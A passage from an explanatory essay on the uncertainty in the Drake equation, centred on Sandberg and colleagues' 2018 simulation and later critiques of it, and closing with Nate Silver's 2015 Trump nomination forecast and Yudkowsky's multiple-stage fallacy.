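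For the same reason, adding stars lowers the chance of an empty galaxy much less than one might expect. With ten times as many stars, that chance would be e^−1000 under the point estimates, but the chance averaged over the unknown rate falls only from 21% to about 8%.

### Drawing from published values

For the real equation, Sandberg and colleagues first collected the published estimates of each of the seven factors. They drew one estimate at random for each factor, multiplied the seven together, and repeated this many times. The mean N was 53 million and the median was 100. In 30% of the draws N was below 1, and in 10% it was below 10^−10, low enough that humanity would probably be alone in the observable universe.

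Sandberg and colleagues reused published estimates that they themselves consider overconfident. They defend this by saying they were not trying to find the true values. They expect the estimates to cover too narrow a range and to lean towards optimism, since sceptics write fewer papers on the subject. If even these estimates give a 30% chance that N is below 1, more defensible ones should give a higher chance.

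That is a reasonable defence of the direction of the result, but the percentages depend on who happened to publish. For fl, the fraction of suitable planets on which life starts, five estimates lie between 10^−30 and 10^−5, and all the others between 0.001 and 1. Adding or removing a few pessimistic papers would noticeably change the 10%. Drawing the factors separately also produces combinations that no author proposed. Sandberg and colleagues count this as an advantage, because an author who expects a crowded Galaxy may unconsciously choose values that lead to one.

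### The origin of life as a rate

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" bases its second simulation on its authors' own judgment of the state of scientific knowledge. It gives six of the factors simple log-uniform distributions over a range and focuses mainly on fl.

They did not guess fl directly. They began with λ, the rate at which life starts in a given volume of suitable material. If a planet has a volume V of this material and it stays suitable for a time t, the expected number of times that life starts there is λVt. The chance that it starts at least once is:

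fl = 1 − e^(−λVt)

The formula turns any rate into a fraction between 0 and 1. If λVt is 10, life is almost certain to start, and if λVt is one in a million, fl is also about one in a million.

All three quantities are uncertain, but not equally. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that t is uncertain by at least three orders of magnitude, from ten million to ten billion years. They put the uncertainty about V at more than 20 orders of magnitude, because life might have been able to start anywhere in the oceans or only in small pockets of brine on ice. The uncertainty about λ could be more than 100 orders of magnitude.

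A range as wide as 100 orders of magnitude follows quite easily if life began with a long molecule whose parts had to be in the right order. With four kinds of building block, a particular sequence of 50 would turn up by chance about once in 10^30 attempts, and one of 150 about once in 10^90. A chemist who is unsure of the necessary length by a factor of three is therefore unsure of the rate by 60 orders of magnitude.

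Sandberg and colleagues compare the origin of life with protein folding. If a protein had to find its folded shape by trying arrangements at random, a molecule of moderate size would take far more than 10^200 times the age of the universe. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has selected ones that do. A similar shortcut may have existed before life began, but it would have needed a different mechanism, and nobody knows of one. Life could still start easily if many different sequences would have worked, or if the chemistry favoured the right ones.

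A second difficulty is that life might start but never become complex. Many biologists think that organisms based on RNA came before the present system of DNA and proteins. That system is extremely stable, with only rare and minor changes in something like 10^40 cell divisions, so replacing one genetic system with another may be very hard. A planet could be full of organisms whose genetic system is too rigid or too fragile to produce anything complex. The paper includes this possibility in fl, which it defines as the fraction of planets with life capable of evolving much further.

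"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses a total uncertainty of 200 orders of magnitude, which it describes as conservative. In the simulation, λVt has a log-normal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, so about 95% of the weight falls within a span of 200. The paper sets the median at one origin of life per planet, a deliberately high value that works against its conclusion. The resulting median for fl is 0.63 and the mean is 0.5.

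In half of the distribution, life starts on most suitable planets. In the other half, it may still start somewhere if there are enough planets, and observers could exist only where it did. This is very different from the creationist argument that life is too improbable to have started by itself.

### A huge mean and an empty Galaxy

These are the distributions that went into the simulation:

| Factor | Distribution | Orders of magnitude |
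|---|---|---|
| R | Log-uniform, 1 to 100 | 2 |
| fp | Log-uniform, 0.1 to 1 | 1 |
| ne | Log-uniform, 0.1 to 1 | 1 |
| fl | From a log-normal rate | About 200 for the rate |
| fi | Log-uniform, 0.001 to 1 | 3 |
| fc | Log-uniform, 0.01 to 1 | 2 |
| L | Log-uniform, 100 to 10 billion years | 8 |

Lumina, a company that makes modelling software, later rebuilt the simulation in *Where is everybody?* and got similar results.

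| | Mean N | Median N | Chance that N is below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published values | 53 million | 100 | 30% |
| Authors' own distributions | 27 million | 0.32 | 52% |
| Lumina's version of these | 27.8 million | 1.8 | 48% |

The gap between 52% and 48% seems to come from a difference in units. Lumina set the standard deviation of the rate at 50 in natural logarithms, which is only about 22 orders of magnitude. This narrower spread puts less weight on extremely low rates.

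The distribution of fl explains how N can have a mean of 27 million and a 52% chance of being below 1. Because the rate is so uncertain, fl is nearly always very close to either 0 or 1, and only about 2% of draws put it between 1% and 99%. In half of the draws, life starts on practically every suitable planet, so N depends on the other six factors and has a mean of about 55 million. In the other half, life is usually so rare that N is close to zero. The average of the two halves is a little over 27 million. Most of the 52% comes from the half in which life is rare, and about five percentage points come from draws in which life is common but the other factors multiply to less than 1.

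The simulation's results closely resemble Alexander's coin example. In 38% of the draws, N is below 10^−10, which would leave humanity alone in the observable universe. Someone who heard only the mean would miss this, expect a crowded Galaxy, and wonder why we have found no one else. Multiplying the medians of the seven distributions would not reveal it either, since that gives an N of 2,000.

The result does not depend much on the six simpler factors. When Sandberg and colleagues fixed all six at the most optimistic values in the literature, they still found a 41% chance that N is below 1 and a 32% chance that it is below 10^−10. Raising the median rate for the origin of life by ten orders of magnitude also makes little difference, because the distribution's standard deviation is 50 orders of magnitude. The chance that N is below 1 falls to about 45%.

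The width of that distribution matters far more. Lumina considered it implausibly wide and tried alternatives. With fl fixed at 1, the chance that N is below 1 was about 10%, and with fl fixed at 0.16 it was 17%. A distribution for fl with a mean of about 0.09 and no long tail of tiny values gave 23%. An empty Galaxy is therefore quite possible even without extreme assumptions about life, mainly because L is so uncertain. But the chance of an empty Galaxy reaches about one half only if extremely low rates are taken seriously, and nearly all of the chance that the observable universe is empty depends on the same assumption. Later critics of the paper concentrated on whether that assumption is justified.

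### Which factors make N uncertain

The distributions can also be used to calculate how much each factor contributes to the uncertainty about N. If the factors are independent, the variance of log N is the sum of the variances of their logarithms. A log-uniform distribution that covers k orders of magnitude has a variance of k²/12, measured in orders of magnitude squared. Because k is squared, the factors with the widest ranges dominate the total.

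The origin of life accounts for more than 99% of the variance of log N, so it helps to leave it out and compare the other six factors:

| Factor | Variance of its logarithm | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| R | 0.33 | 5% |
| fp | 0.08 | 1% |
| ne | 0.08 | 1% |
| fi | 0.75 | 11% |
| fc | 0.33 | 5% |
| L | 5.33 | 77% |

With fl still excluded, the three astronomical factors, R, fp and ne, account for about 7% of the variance in log N. If astronomers measured all three perfectly, the standard deviation of log N would fall only from 2.63 to 2.53 orders of magnitude, whereas perfect knowledge of L would cut it to 1.26. The 7% is an overestimate, because Sandberg and colleagues used an uncertainty of two orders of magnitude for star formation but think the real uncertainty is less than one.

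L's large share depends on its range of eight orders of magnitude, and the upper end of that range comes from the equation's assumption that civilisations appear and disappear at steady rates. In his essay *The Drake equation and correlations*, Sandberg points out that if civilisations lasted a trillion years, none would have died out yet and their number would still be climbing, so the equation's result would not describe the present Galaxy. He therefore caps L at ten billion years.

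Adding the variances is correct only if the factors are independent, an assumption also built into the simulation. Sandberg thinks this is roughly right, since whatever determines the number of Earth-like planets probably has little to do with how long civilisations last. The exceptions he considers mostly affect where civilisations are. For example, if life spreads between planetary systems, civilisations will form clusters, and in his simulation the nearest neighbour was sometimes less than half as far away as it would be without clustering. A factor of two in distance is small compared with the ranges in the table. He thinks a strong link between the factors is likely only if some civilisation has been altering the universe on a large scale, by planting life or destroying competitors.

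### How far down the range should go

The physicist Max Tegmark had reached a similar conclusion in 2014 with a shorter argument. He knew nothing about the distance to the nearest other civilisation, so he gave equal weight to each order of magnitude. We have seen no sign of another civilisation in our Galaxy, which makes distances below about 10^21 metres unlikely. The edge of the observable universe is at about 10^27 metres. That leaves only six orders of magnitude in which humans could ever observe a neighbour, and an unlimited number beyond. He concluded that humanity is probably alone in the observable universe.

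Lacki (2016), in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, objects that this argument sets no lower limit on the probability of intelligent life on a planet. If the number of possible states of the observable universe sets the limit, the exponent of that probability could be as low as about −10^122. A log-uniform distribution over that range leaves a chance of only about 10^−122 that anyone else exists within view. No evidence could then change a person's mind. Even someone who apparently met an alien would have to conclude that fraud or hallucination was more likely.

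Lacki's alternative starts from the number of conditions that a planet must meet before intelligence evolves. If, for simplicity, the conditions are independent and each holds with probability one half, ten conditions give a probability of about one in a thousand, and 100 conditions give about 10^−30. People disagree about the order of magnitude of the number of conditions, so he gives equal weight to the ranges 1 to 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and so on. The logarithm of the probability then has a log-uniform distribution, which is why the approach is called "log log". With roughly 5 × 10^20 rocky planets within view, other civilisations are likely if there are fewer than about 70 conditions, and this distribution gives that possibility considerable weight.

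Lacki calculated the chance that humanity is alone by averaging e^(−Mq) over the unknown rate, as Sandberg and colleagues did in their toy case two years later. He found an 18% chance that other intelligent life exists in the observable universe. Under other assumptions about the lowest possible probability and the number of chances each planet gets, the result ranged from 1.4% to 47%.

Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge both arguments as close relatives of their own. They tried to base their ranges on chemistry, biology and published estimates instead of near-total ignorance, and their ranges span hundreds of orders of magnitude instead of 10^122 of them. Before accounting for the lack of detected aliens, they estimate a 62% chance that N is at least 10^−10, the threshold below which they count humanity as alone in the observable universe. That is far above Lacki's 18%, because Lacki and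 Sandberg's team chose different distributions for something nobody has measured.

### Taking the empty sky into account

Sandberg and colleagues then use Bayes' rule to account for the fact that astronomers have found no one. They multiply the weight of each possible N by the chance of finding no one if that N were correct, and rescale the weights so they add up to 1. For example, a crowded Galaxy and an empty one might start out equally likely. If a search would miss a crowded Galaxy 90% of the time, finding no one raises the chance of an empty Galaxy only from 50% to 53%. If the search would miss a crowded Galaxy just 1% of the time, the chance rises to 99%.

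The 2018 analysis considers four descriptions of the evidence separately. The first is that a search of 1,000 stars found nothing, and the second is that there is no civilisation within 18 parsecs (about 59 light years). The third is that a survey of 100,000 galaxies found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight. For this one, the analysis assumes a 50% chance that such civilisations are possible and a 1% chance that any given civilisation becomes one. The fourth is that no civilisation has permanently settled our part of the Galaxy.

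| Evidence | N below 1 | N below 10^−10 | Median fl | Median L, in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% | 0.64 | 1 million |
| 1,000 stars searched | 53% | 39% | 0.09 | 860,000 |
| No one within 18 parsecs | 57% | 42% | 0.000003 | 450,000 |
| No galaxy-wide users of starlight | 66% | 54% | 4 × 10^−19 | 900,000 |
| No settlement | 99.6% | 85% | 3 × 10^−38 | 1 million |

The estimated chance that we are alone is therefore between 53% and 99.6% for the Galaxy and between 39% and 85% for the observable universe. Failed searches for signals barely change these estimates. If a galaxy had a million civilisations among 100 billion stars, a search of 1,000 random stars would still find nothing 99% of the time, so finding nothing rules out only galaxies with far more civilisations.

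The argument from settlement is much stronger because a single civilisation could be enough to settle the Galaxy. Most published estimates of how long that would take are around ten million years, a small fraction of the Galaxy's age. If one civilisation had set out early enough and lasted, it should be here by now.

Some of the formulas printed in the preprint do not match these results. For the observation that no civilisation lies within a distance d, the preprint has:

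Pr(no detection) = 1 − e^(−4π(N/V)d³/3)

Here V is the volume of the Galaxy. If civilisations are scattered at random, the expected number within distance d is their density, N/V, times the volume of a sphere, 4πd³/3. The chance that there are none is e raised to the power of minus that number. The printed expression is 1 minus this, the chance that there is at least one. With N = 0, it gives a probability of 0 for finding no one, when the correct value is 1. Using it would have shifted the weight towards large values of N, but the reported mean drops from 27 million to 78,000, so the calculation evidently used the correct expression and the mistake is in the printed one.

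Lumina noticed that the printed formula for the survey of galaxies doesn't contain N. The formula therefore multiplies every weight by the same number, which has no effect after rescaling, so it could not have changed 52% to 66%. A supplement to the paper has a more plausible version.

The settlement formula matters more because it supports the highest figures. It has two terms, and the second leaves a chance of at least two thirds that humans would see no settlers even if the Galaxy had produced many civilisations. The formula could therefore raise 52% to 62% at most. The 99.6% presumably comes from one of the alternative models in the supplement, but Lumina could not reproduce the settlement results either. The figure is not arbitrary, since a simpler model in which permanent settlers would certainly be noticed gives a probability close to 1, but it is only as reliable as the assumption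 that some civilisation would spread, last and be visible.

Sandberg and colleagues allow for a systematic mistake of this kind, such as failing to recognise aliens or overlooking a technical barrier to interstellar travel. They say their qualitative conclusions hold unless such a mistake is very probable. The numbers are more sensitive, and the 99.6% probability falls to about two thirds if there is an even chance that the absence of settlers is not evidence either way.

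### Why the correction falls on the origin of life

The lack of any sign of other civilizations is evidence that at least one factor is smaller than people might have thought, but it does not show which one. In the simulation, nearly all of the correction is to fl. Its median drops by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, depending on the evidence, while the median of L drops by at most a factor of about two.

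This happens because the distribution for fl extends to far smaller values than the one for L. In draws where fl is 10^−40, the Galaxy is empty whether civilisations last a century or a billion years. The evidence fits those draws, so their weight grows, but the values of L in them keep the same spread. For a short L alone to explain the evidence, it would have to offset all the other factors, and in these distributions L cannot go below 100 years.

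The difference affects what people conclude about the future. The economist Robin Hanson used the name Great Filter for whatever makes it so unlikely that lifeless matter will develop into a civilisation visible across space. If the filter is early, for example because life rarely starts, humanity has already passed it. If it is late, technological civilisations tend to die out or never spread, and humanity should expect the same. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people should hope not to find life elsewhere, because such a discovery would make an early filter less likely and a late one more likely.

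Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the empty sky is mainly evidence that life is rare, and only very weak evidence that humanity will soon die out. This conclusion depends on the widths of the distributions they chose. They acknowledge that it would no longer hold if the uncertainty about the early factors shrank to less than about seven orders of magnitude, or if fc turned out to be as uncertain as the origin of life. An early filter would not make humanity safe either, since a species can pass one obstacle and still fail at another. Verendel and Häggström, in *Fermi's paradox, Extraterrestrial Life and the Future of Humanity*, had already tested Hanson and Bostrom's argument with Bayes' rule and found that the answer depends critically on the starting distribution.

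Lumina calculated how the distribution of N would change if scientists found microbes on Saturn's moon Titan that had originated separately from life on Earth. In its version of the model, the chance that N is below 1 would drop from 48.5% to 6.6%. The discovery would make almost all the draws with a tiny fl untenable, and the result would be nearly the same as assuming from the start that life begins on every suitable planet.

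## Replies to the 2018 analysis

Nearly all the uncertainty in the main 2018 simulation comes from fl, the fraction of suitable planets on which life starts. Sandberg and colleagues gave the underlying rate a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, a figure they chose by judgment rather than measurement. Critics have asked whether such a wide range reflects the state of science or only a willingness to consider extreme possibilities. Others object that the analysis ignores the one civilisation known to exist, treats the factors as unrelated, or leaves some out.

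### How wide the range should be

The best defence of the 2018 result is that it does not depend entirely on this choice. In the simulation that uses only published estimates, the chance that N is below 1 is 30%. Sandberg and colleagues checked whether a few unusual papers were responsible by bootstrapping, which means repeating a calculation on many random resamples of the data. This gave an interval of 27% to 52% for the Galaxy. The interval for the observable universe was lower, at 0.2% to 20%, because very few papers give values low enough to leave it empty.

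Some of those very low values are also weak evidence about chemistry. Harold Blum's, published in 1965, is the probability that humans would exist in exactly their present form. The physicist Frank Tipler inferred his 1980 value from the absence of alien probes, and it covers life, intelligence and technology together. Using it as a starting value for fl and then updating on the lack of detected aliens counts the same evidence twice.

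Suppose that fl is instead treated like the other fractions and given a much narrower range, with equal weight on each order of magnitude from 0.001 to 1, where most published estimates lie. If the other six factors keep their 2018 distributions, the chance that N is below 1 is still about 26%, which supports the claim that the Galaxy may well be empty. But N cannot fall below 10^−8 even if every factor takes its lowest value, so the chance that it is below 10^−10 is zero, and the claim about the observable universe no longer holds.

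The 2018 method can also raise the estimated probability that life is rare in response to a discovery that should lower it. If chemists find that life might use a different genetic molecule, they have found a possible new route to life, but they have also added uncertainty about fl. Widening the range for fl mostly adds very low values, since fl cannot exceed 1. Yet separate routes add to the rate at which life starts, so life is rare only if all of them are slow. If each route independently has a 50% chance of being too slow to matter, two routes leave a 25% chance that life is rare, and three leave 12.5%. The routes are probably not independent, however, since each needs some molecule to start copying itself. The high median in the 2018 analysis also leaves some room for unknown routes.

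Sandberg and colleagues found that moving the median number of origins of life per planet by ten orders of magnitude hardly changes the result, but Lumina's reconstruction shows that moving it by seventy does. The 2018 paper describes the rate in two ways, as a single log-normal distribution and as the product of a rate per volume, a volume and a time. Lumina could not tell which version produced which result, so it built both. The first gives a 48% chance that N is below 1, and the second gives 84%. The main difference is that the median is 1 in the first version and about 10^−70 in the second.

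### Life's early start on Earth

Observations of Earth might narrow the range. Oceans formed about 4.4 billion years ago and life appeared within a few hundred million years, which suggests that life starts easily. But if intelligence usually takes about four billion years to evolve, observers would see an early start on their own planet whether or not life starts easily, because a planet where life started late would become uninhabitable before intelligence evolved.

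In *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, the astronomer Kipping (2025) calculated how much evidence remains after allowing for this. He compared the hypothesis that life typically starts quickly relative to the lifespan of Earth's biosphere with the hypothesis that it typically starts slowly. If the biosphere lasts for a time T and the first sign of life appears after a time t, the evidence multiplies the odds of a quick start by at least T/(2t). He took T to be 5.3 billion years, since the brightening Sun may end life on Earth in about 0.9 billion years.

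| Earliest sign of life | Age in billions of years | Minimum odds for a quick start |
|---|---|---|
| Undisputed microfossils, Western Australia | 3.465 | 2.8 to 1 |
| Fossil structures, Greenland | 3.7 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Carbon isotopes in zircon crystals | 4.1 | 8.7 to 1 |
| Last common ancestor of all living things | 4.2 | 13 to 1 |

The first row comes from applying Kipping's formula to a date from *The unreasonable likelihood of being* (2025), and the others are his own results. Moody and colleagues estimated the last date in 2024 from the differences between duplicated genes, using fossils and isotopes to calibrate the rate of change. They also concluded that this ancestor already had much of the chemistry of modern microbes and some immune defences, and that it lived among other microbes. Either all of that developed within about 200 million years of the first oceans, which would make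 early evolution remarkably fast, or the date is too early. Kipping acknowledges that the date may not stand up to scrutiny.

Odds of 13 to 1, taken at face value, would greatly change the 2018 result. The simulation starts with roughly even odds between common and rare life, so the chance that life is rare would fall to one in fourteen. The chance that N is below 1 would drop from 52% to about 16%, and the chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe would drop from 38% to about 5%.

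However, the odds do not apply directly to fl in the 2018 analysis, because they cover only planets with conditions like Earth's, and Kipping stresses that these conditions could be extremely rare. In that analysis, fl includes every requirement beyond a rocky planet in a habitable zone, so it could be tiny even if life starts quickly wherever conditions match those of the early Earth.

In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) show that life's early start on Earth also gives little evidence of whether life is rare or extremely rare. Once the rate at which life originates is fairly low, lowering it further barely affects how early life should appear on planets that have observers. A rate of one origin per million planets and a rate of one per 10^50 therefore fit the date of life's origin on Earth about equally well. They add that an influential earlier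 analysis by Lineweaver and Davis found strong evidence for a high rate largely because its prior distribution already favoured one.

### Hard steps after the origin of life

The 2018 simulation gave fi, the fraction of planets with life on which intelligence evolves, a range of only three orders of magnitude. An argument by the physicist Brandon Carter suggests this range is too narrow. Carter noted in 1983 that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's life, and saw no reason why the time evolution needs should match the lifetime of a star. If evolution were typically much faster, humans should have found themselves on a younger Earth. He concluded that it is typically much slower, and that Earth got through one or two very improbable "hard steps" by luck. The chance of completing n such steps within a time t grows as t^n, so with several steps most successes come late. With five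 steps, about three quarters of successes come in the last quarter of the available time.

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) offer a different explanation for the timing. They examine five popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, cells with a nucleus, animals, and humans. These are on average 0.84 billion years apart, and spaced roughly as evenly as Carter's model predicts. But they argue that Earth's surface was at first unsuitable for some of these steps, and that each could happen only after the environment had changed. Humans would then have appeared late because the conditions they need developed late. A step that seems to have happened only once need not be improbable either, since other lineages may have taken it and died out.

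Mills and colleagues propose a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and do not claim to have disproved it. If they are right, there is one fewer reason to give fi a wider range. But an environment that took billions of years to develop on Earth might never develop on most planets, so fi could still be low. Their work has little effect on the 2018 percentages, which depend mainly on the origin of life.

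### Our own existence as evidence

The 2018 distribution includes values of N so low that no civilisation would be likely to arise anywhere in the observable universe, yet one did. Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, argue that this counts against such values. Let n be the expected number of active civilisations in the observable universe, including ours. If civilisations arise independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^−n. This is 5% when n is 0.051, so Baak and Snoek exclude all lower values at the 95% confidence level. For the Galaxy, the same limit is an N of 8 × 10^−13. They rebuilt the 2018 simulation, removed every draw below the limit and rescaled the rest:

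| | Below 1 expected in the Galaxy | Below 1 expected in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Original simulation | 52% | 38% |
| Baak and Snoek's version | 48% | 26% |
| The same, with the lower limit | 32% | 2.4% |

The limit accounts only for the fall from 26% to 2.4%. Most of the gap between 38% and 26% probably comes from the same difference in units as in Lumina's version.

The limit has such a large effect because humanity is likely to be alone only if n lies in a narrow band, high enough for one civilisation but too low for two. A distribution that covers dozens of orders of magnitude puts little weight on that band. Once the limit removes the values below the band, nearly all the remaining weight is far above it.

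Baak and Snoek condition only on the observable universe containing at least one civilisation. They do not use the date when life started, and they leave the absence of visible aliens to future work. They acknowledge that their result depends on treating humanity's existence as informative, a premise they take from Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*. Carter had argued that observers are certain to find life on their own planet whether life is common or rare, so finding it is no evidence either way. Whitmire replies that this reasoning would make any known fact useless as evidence, and that the right test is how probable the fact was beforehand. For example, 100 heads in a row are a good reason to think a coin is biased, even though the tosses are over.

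Whitmire is right about coins, but someone who tosses a coin sees the result either way, while nobody sees the result on a planet where life fails to start. A closer comparison is a lottery whose organisers telephone only the winners. The call is evidence that enough people bought tickets for somebody to win, but not that each ticket had a good chance.

Kipping (2021), in *A Stationary Drake Equation Distribution as a Balance of Birth-Death Processes*, takes the opposite view to Whitmire. In his version of the equation, civilisations appear at random at an average rate λC, and each faces a constant risk of collapse λL. The number that exist at any time then follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of independent random events, with a mean of λC/λL. If one civilisation appears every 1,000 years on average and the average one lasts 10,000 years, the mean is 10. Observers cannot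 exist in a galaxy without civilisations, so Kipping excludes that case from the start. The probability of finding at least one civilisation is then 1 for any mean, so finding one is no evidence about the mean.

If the mean is x, the chance that observers are not alone is 1 − x/(e^x − 1), which passes one half when x is about 1.26. Baak and Snoek use an equivalent formula to calculate a 42% chance when n is 1. They agree with Kipping on how many neighbours to expect for a given mean, but disagree about whether observers can learn anything about the mean from their own existence.

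Brewer and colleagues offer a framework that helps to settle this. They multiply the probability that a particular observer exists by the probability of being that observer among all who exist. The first is proportional to the number of observers and the second is inversely proportional to it, so they cancel, except that there must be at least one observer. Existing is therefore evidence only against rates so low that there would probably be no observers anywhere. Without the second probability, someone who began with log-uniform distributions would become 99.9% sure, merely from existing, that life starts on more than one suitable planet in a thousand.

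This supports a lower limit without Whitmire's premise. It is also compatible with ignoring our existence, as Kipping does, if the starting distribution already accounts for it. The 2018 distribution does not, because Sandberg and colleagues based it on chemistry and included rates at which observers would almost certainly never arise.

But the limit should apply to the whole universe, not just the observable part. Baak and Snoek reject a limit based on the Galaxy alone because civilisations could have arisen around any available star. The observable universe is only the region whose light has had time to reach Earth, so the same reasoning applies to stars beyond it. Cosmologists generally expect the whole universe to be much larger, and observers anywhere in it would find at least one civilisation, their own, in the part they can see.

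Applying the limit to the whole universe raises the 2.4% to about 11% if the universe is a million times larger than the observable part, and to about 17% if it is a trillion times larger. If it is infinite, the limit excludes nothing and the result returns to 26%. Because of observer selection, the 2.4% is right only if there is little or nothing beyond the observable universe, though our existence still counts as evidence.

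### Factors that rise and fall together

Verendel and Häggström had raised a different problem in 2015, that the result can depend on whether the probabilities are treated as independent. They divided the path to a civilisation visible across the universe into three probabilities: r, that life starts on a suitable planet; s, that it then reaches humanity's level; and q, that it goes on to become visible. When they treated the three as independent, with either uniform or log-uniform distributions, discovering microbes on another planet lowered the expected value of q, which was bad news for humanity's future. But the probabilities might be related, because a universe could be generally favourable or generally hostile to complexity. When Verendel and Häggström made the three always equal, discovering microbes raised the expected value of q.

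Sandberg and colleagues reply that Drake's factors were meant to stand for independent groups of causes. They also tested two possible links, the spread of life between planets and gamma-ray bursts that affect many planets at once, and found only modest effects. Both are physical connections between events in different places. The reply does not address Verendel and Häggström's concern about beliefs, which is that learning that one step is easy may be a reason to expect the others to be easy too.

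Such a link makes an empty galaxy easier to explain in the 2018 paper's nine-factor example. If all nine factors are always equal instead of independent, the chance of an empty galaxy rises from 21% to 28% and the mean number of civilisations rises from 100 to 5,120. Both increase because high factors no longer offset low ones.

The more serious challenge is to the conclusion that the empty sky is only weak evidence about humanity's future. With 10^22 suitable planets, the absence of visible civilisations suggests that r × s × q is below about 10^−22. If the three are equal, each, including q, must be below about one in 20 million. Verendel and Häggström thought this assumption of perfect correlation too extreme, but proved that discovering life can still raise the expected value of q under a less rigid distribution.

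### Which factors to multiply

Drake's seven factors leave out several ways N could be higher. Life might start on moons, or more than once on a planet, and several intelligent species might arise one after another. Even if habitable moons multiplied N by ten, the probability that N is below 1 in the 2018 analysis would fall by only about four percentage points. The spread of life between stars could matter much more, because a single origin might then supply many planets and N would no longer be proportional to the rate at which life starts.

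*Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) describes a simulation that uses different quantities, including how long life takes to reach space, how likely it is to go extinct on the way, and how long its space age lasts. A paradox always arose when life reached space in less than about a billion years on average, or when extinction was unlikely at every stage. A long space age did not necessarily cause one. How often a paradox arose overall depended on which scenarios the simulation included, so using different quantities still requires choosing how much weight to give each possibility.

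### What survives the objections

None of these replies justifies going back to point estimates. Suppose life starts on every suitable planet, so that fl is exactly 1. Multiplying the medians of the other six factors gives an N of about 3,200, and anyone who trusted that number would put the chance of an empty Galaxy at e^−3200. But the 2018 distributions for those six factors give a 10% chance that N is below 1, so an empty Galaxy should not be astonishing even if fl is 1.

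A sceptic might reply that the 2018 analysis settles nothing, because optimists and pessimists have always disagreed about the factors, and giving weight to both sides will always produce a result in between. But the Fermi paradox arises only for people who are confident that every factor is reasonably high, and nobody has enough evidence to be.

The probability that we are alone in the observable universe can be anywhere from zero to 38% or more, depending mainly on how much weight very low rates for the origin of life deserve. The case against point estimates does not help in choosing that weight.

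## Nate Silver's 2015 forecast and the objection to multiplying stages

Although nobody can yet compare an estimate of N with the true number of civilisations, people can eventually check a chain estimate about a single event with a deadline. In the best-known example, from August 2015, Nate Silver, the statistician who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination at about 2%. Trump won it the following year, and critics of chain estimates have cited the forecast ever since.

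### Six stages at 50%

Silver called his article "Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom". Trump would have to survive an early free-for-all among many candidates, a period of heightened scrutiny, the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame that might last until the party convention. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance at each stage. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1/64, or about 1.6%.

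By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. The forecast gave him a 50% chance at each of the remaining two, which implied a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets, where people bet on such events, put it at about 74%. Trump's last rivals withdrew in early May, and there was no convention fight.

Silver had raised his estimate in the meantime, though not by enough. In November he still thought the chance was above zero but "(considerably) less than 20 percent", according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*. By early January he was at 12 or 13%, as Morris (2016) reports in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*. That was already higher than the figure of about 6% that multiplying the stages would have given, even with the first two counted as passed.

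In May 2016 Silver published a retrospective. "We didn't just get unlucky," he wrote, in a passage quoted by Business Insider. "We made a big mistake, along with a couple of marginal ones." The big mistake was basing the early forecasts on what he called "subjective odds" instead of a statistical model. He and his colleagues had expressed these odds as percentages, which made them look more precise than they were. They had no model because Silver thought there was too little history to build one on. The present nomination process dates only from 1972, and the data are patchy.

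Silver also calculated what he should have said, and arrived at 10 to 12%. A reader's comment on *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (Wang, 2016) describes the method. Silver counted six or eight earlier candidates who resembled Trump, none of whom had won. If every success rate from 0 to 1 is assumed equally likely at the start, the expected rate after n straight failures is 1/(n + 2), which gives 12.5% after six failures and 10% after eight. The reader also noted that the result depends heavily on the starting assumption. About sixteen candidates were running, so someone might have started from 1 in 16 instead. If that figure carries as much weight as sixteen past cases, the answer falls to between 4 and 5%.

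Sam Wang, a Princeton neuroscientist who analyses polls, thought the revision looked rigorous but wasn't. In his view, it was high enough to reduce Silver's embarrassment and low enough to keep him credible, and he doubted that Silver would have made it if Trump had lost. Wang preferred to rely on polls, which clearly pointed to Trump by January. But he conceded in *Did data journalism lose* that in July 2015 Trump's success might have been short-lived. A low figure was therefore easier to defend in August than in the new year.

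### Yudkowsky's objection

In March 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and human reasoning, used Silver's article to illustrate what he named the multiple-stage fallacy. In this fallacy, someone lists the stages an event must pass through, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a small number. Yudkowsky accepted that a low forecast for Trump might have been reasonable in August 2015, but he objected to Silver's method. He thought three separate errors usually make such estimates too low.

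The most important error is failing to use conditional probabilities. Suppose all the jelly beans in a jar are the same colour, which is equally likely to be red or any of nine others. Each bean, considered alone, has a 1 in 10 chance of being red, and multiplying that chance for six beans gives one in a million. But if the first bean is red, they all are, so the true chance of six red beans is 1 in 10.

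Few real cases are so clear-cut. Suppose instead that a very large jar probably holds equal numbers of red and green beans, but that there is a 10% chance it holds only red ones. Every red bean then makes an all-red jar more likely:

| Bean | Chance of red, if all earlier beans were red | Chance that all beans so far are red |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55.0% |
| 2 | 59% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 65% | 21.3% |
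| 4 | 74% | 15.6% |
| 5 | 82% | 12.8% |
| 6 | 89% | 11.4% |

Someone who used 55% for every bean would put the chance of six reds at 2.8%, about a quarter of the true figure. After four reds, the same person would put the chance of two more at 30%, when the right answer is 73%. The jar is invented, but its numbers are close to those in Silver's case, where the forecast was 2%, the revised figure was 10 to 12%, and the market price after four stages was 74%.

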